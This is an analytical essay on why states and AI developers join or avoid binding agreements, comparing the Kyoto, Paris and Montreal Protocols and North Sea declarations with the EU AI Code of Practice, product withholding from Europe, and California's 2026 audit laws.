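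Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol had complied, although nine had to use credits. This figure leaves out the United States and Canada and includes former communist countries whose emissions had collapsed with their heavy industry after 1990, so it illustrates the selection problem that Downs and his co-authors described.

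The Kyoto Protocol fits the claim that deep binding agreements lose members, but depth was not the only reason for the losses. The US Senate objected partly because the Protocol set no limits for competitors such as China, and it might have accepted the same American target in a treaty that did. Canada ratified the Protocol under a Liberal government and withdrew under a Conservative one.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. Countries are legally required to submit a target and report on progress, but not to reach the target. Nearly every country joined. But the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, although it could have set itself an easier target at any time. Limited legal duties therefore did not stop a government that objected to the whole agreement from leaving.

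Wide membership has not made up for modest pledges either. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. The Paris goal is to stay well below 2°C. In the first example above, the ten states would cut 55 units if each pledged as much as it could accept, more than under any uniform treaty. But a Paris-style agreement does not make them pledge that much, and a state can promise what it was going to do anyway.

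### Trade and money in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol required its members to phase out chemicals that whole industries used, and by 2009 every UN member state had ratified it. Its negotiators made staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Such bans cost a non-member little when a treaty has few members, but each new member closes another market to non-members, until staying out costs more than joining.

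The Protocol also could not take effect until at least eleven states representing two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. Early members therefore knew they would not make sacrifices alone.

Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay their additional costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

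In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett attributed much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions. He considered them a credible threat because imposing them would do members little harm. But the ozone problem was unusually favourable to cooperation. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes became available within a few years, and American officials expected the United States to gain more than it spent even if it acted alone. A comparable trade ban for greenhouse gases would affect almost everything that countries sell.

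The Montreal Protocol shows that demanding binding rules do not always drive members away. Unlike Montreal, the Kyoto Protocol did not restrict trade with countries outside it, so the penalty Canada faced for missing its emissions target gave it a reason to leave.

### Declarations before rules in the North Sea

Another approach is to agree on ambitious goals first and make them binding later. *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) examines this sequence. By the 1980s, the countries around the North Sea already had binding conventions on marine pollution, but the commissions that ran them made slow progress. Environment ministers began holding separate conferences and issuing declarations with no legal force.

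At their London conference in 1987, ministers promised to cut both dangerous substances and the nutrients that reached vulnerable waters by about half between 1985 and 1995, and to phase out the dumping of industrial waste at sea. Governments could accept these targets more easily because no court would enforce them. But the targets were specific enough for others to check, and the ministers had to report on them at a later meeting.

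The commissions then made several of the promises legally binding, and in 1991 the European Community adopted directives on urban sewage and on nitrates from farms. The United Kingdom, long the most reluctant of these countries, agreed to stop dumping sewage sludge at sea by the end of 1998. In 1992, governments replaced the old conventions with a single one that allowed binding decisions.

Most of the countries roughly halved their phosphorus pollution, much of which came from sewage works and detergents. Nitrogen pollution fell much less, because most of it came from farms, and governments were slow to confront farmers even after the rules became binding.

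Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a piecemeal approach*, consider a similar sequence for an AI treaty. States would first join a framework convention with loosely specified duties, then add the details through later protocols, as they did for the ozone layer. Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid that covers a wide range of issues but sets specific duties from the start where states already agree.

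Other proposals would require much more of states immediately. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development of a model whose risks were unacceptable. The proposals they reviewed would regulate models above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. The lowest is 1/100,000 of California's threshold, so it would cover many more developers and probably meet far more resistance.

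AI rules in the United States have partly followed the North Sea pattern, since California based its law on practices that companies had already promised. But the governments that made the North Sea declarations also decided whether to turn them into law, while an AI company does not control what a legislature does with its promises. This gives the company a reason to promise less.

### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

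The EU Code of Practice is the closest AI equivalent to a treaty that companies can choose to join, but a company that does not sign it must still meet all its duties under the AI Act.

About 26 companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the first weeks, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Some companies, such as Accexible, were on the Commission's list in April but not in September. None of the largest developers were among them. The list doesn't include reasons, so these companies may have withdrawn, merged or stopped offering models.

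The Code's signatories make an interesting comparison with those of the White House accord of September 2026, which demands far less:

| Company | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed in full | Did not sign |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |

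Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the accord, even though the Code is more demanding. How demanding a document is therefore does not alone determine which companies sign it. Their reasons for staying out of the accord are not public, but the Code, unlike the accord, gave them an easier way to comply with a law they had to obey anyway.

The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the advantages of signing the Code. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow it, and promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they could not carry out every commitment immediately. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The same article reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

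Companies that do not sign the Code have to tell the AI Office which measures they use and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's, point by point, so in practice a company that refuses the Code still has to study it closely. Companies that do not sign may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

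Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still had not signed in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt the company from the Act either, because models that pose systemic risk must meet all the requirements whatever their licence.

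xAI's choice is better evidence about safety rules in particular. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company's statement that it "supports AI safety". xAI said in the same statement that the Code's copyright provisions were an overreach. It therefore accepted the most demanding safety commitments and refused the two chapters on transparency and copyright, which it now has to satisfy by other means.

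A company that signs the Code can also withdraw at any time. The Commission will review the Code at least every two years, but it can only invite signatories to accept a new version, so a company can decline and stay with the old text. A company that does this has less protection than a state that stays out of a Montreal Protocol amendment, because the Commission can still ask whether the company complies with the Act.

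Early enforcement suggests that companies gain little freedom by not signing the Code. In late August 2026, soon after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission asked companies about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including some Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Fewer companies than that had signed the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents.

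### Products that companies withheld from Europe

A developer that finds a law too burdensome can keep its product out of the market. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code.

The best data come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. The best-performing model of the time arrived late in the EU only once, when Anthropic launched the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days after launching it in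 the United States. European developers could already build on the model through Anthropic's API.

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets, and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. Data protection law caused most of the problems, especially its rules on training models with personal data. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, blaming "primarily the GDPR", the EU's main privacy law. Britain kept similar privacy rules after leaving the EU but had fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to less aggressive enforcement and quicker official guidance.

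GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. More encouragingly, delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe.

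GovAI had to infer the causes from public sources, and companies may prefer to blame a regulator for a delay that also had commercial or technical reasons. The study has not had formal peer review. It counts only models that were released somewhere, so it would miss a product that a developer abandoned altogether because of a law.

More recent cases involve several kinds of law:

| Product | What the company did | Main reason |
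|---|---|---|
| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | Launched without the EU on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches | Competition law |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, June 2026 | Shut down all access | US national-security restriction on foreign users |
| Future Claude models | Anthropic will add a hidden watermark to their text | AI Act; the company chose to comply |

Apple blamed its delay of Siri AI in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, which limits how large platforms can favour their own services. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that Apple had proposed a special European version and that the Commission had rejected its suggestions. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* adds that the assistant was also unavailable in China. Neither case concerned testing for dangerous abilities.

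The American restriction had a more drastic effect than any European safety rule so far. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), Anthropic said it could not reliably keep foreign nationals from using the models, so it shut out everyone. GovAI suggests that US national-security concerns may now limit European access to frontier models more than European regulation does. The case also shows that a rule can make a company withdraw when the company has no dependable way to comply. Anthropic could have paid for an expensive test, but it could not reliably check every user's nationality.

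By contrast, Anthropic responded to the AI Act's transparency rules by adding a watermark to its product. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that readers will not be able to notice it. Adapting costs little compared with losing a market as large as the EU. The prospect of that loss encourages developers to comply, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions encouraged countries to join. A small jurisdiction that passed the same law would have less leverage, because a developer could more easily do without its customers.

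### Developers that asked for binding rules

Two leading developers supported binding rules in 2026, which suggests that such rules don't repel them. Anthropic proposed an agency that could block deployments, and OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53. In September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

A company can want a law that restricts it if the law also stops careless rivals from taking its business. A developer that already runs expensive tests gains the most from a law requiring them, because the law adds little to its costs but much more to the costs of rivals that skip them.

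Developers may also want a federal law to escape stricter or conflicting state ones. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. A company can call for national rules without committing to anything, and can still lobby for weak ones. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is stronger evidence that a developer will accept binding rules, because it supported a particular bill that was about to bind it, though the bill mostly required what Anthropic already did.

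Critics object that large companies favour regulation because it protects them from smaller competitors. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how companies can gain by increasing their competitors' costs. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits, lawyers and reports cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion.

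There is some evidence of such a burden in Europe. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey in which nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of small American ones. A trade group for app developers ran the survey, and the question was about regulation in general. The gap therefore cannot be attributed to safety rules for frontier models, which few small companies train.

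Supporters of the American state laws reply that legislators wrote them to spare small companies. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and not to start-ups that build applications on someone else's model. This answers most of the objection for small firms, but it is less convincing for a fast-growing challenger about to cross the threshold. The EU's strictest duties have no revenue threshold.

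The objection would also be stronger if the law required particular methods that the largest developers had designed. The signatories of the White House accord are to write common standards, and a later law could adopt them. A new competitor would then have to follow rules that its rivals had chosen. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting companies choose how to meet a required level of safety, and by giving outsiders a say in the standards.

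### What companies gain by joining

California tried another way to attract developers in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside audits. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

Under early versions of SB 813, verifiers would have certified models that met their requirements, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Certification offered developers a substantial reward because, as LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* explains, it could have protected them from liability in lawsuits over harm from the model.

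Legislators removed that protection. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use a verifier, and the state does not endorse any model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

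Replacing complete immunity with a lower chance of losing in court greatly reduces a developer's incentive to buy an audit. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a lawsuit worth $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million. It would pay $3 million for an audit that gave it complete immunity. If the audit only reduced its chance of losing by a fifth, the expected saving would be $2 million, less than the price of the audit, and the developer would need some other reason to buy one.

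Immunity could have deprived people harmed by a certified model of their right to compensation, and it would have given certified developers less reason to fix dangers that the verifier had missed. Companies would also have looked for the most lenient verifier. The final law guards against some of these problems by forbidding verifiers to accept payment that depends on the result and requiring them to be independent of the companies they assess.

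AB 1405 mainly places duties on auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, and they must avoid conflicts of interest, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct. The summary lists no benefit for developers that hire a registered auditor, although customers and insurers may trust the results more.

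Neither law therefore gives developers much reason to volunteer for an audit now. The state has until 2028 to set the criteria for verifiers and until 2029 to open the register. The two laws could matter more as preparation for a binding rule. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. A developer that expects audits to become compulsory, as they will in Illinois in 2028, may have one early to find its weaknesses before a regulator can penalise it for them.

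Regulators can also offer a company a smoother launch. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports that before releasing its AI agent Muse in the UK in November 2026, Meta discussed its legal duties with the privacy and competition regulators, agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting, and changed some of its terms. Meta accepted this voluntary scheme even though it had refused the EU Code. However, the scheme covered only one product, and both regulators would still have had legal powers over it if Meta had refused.
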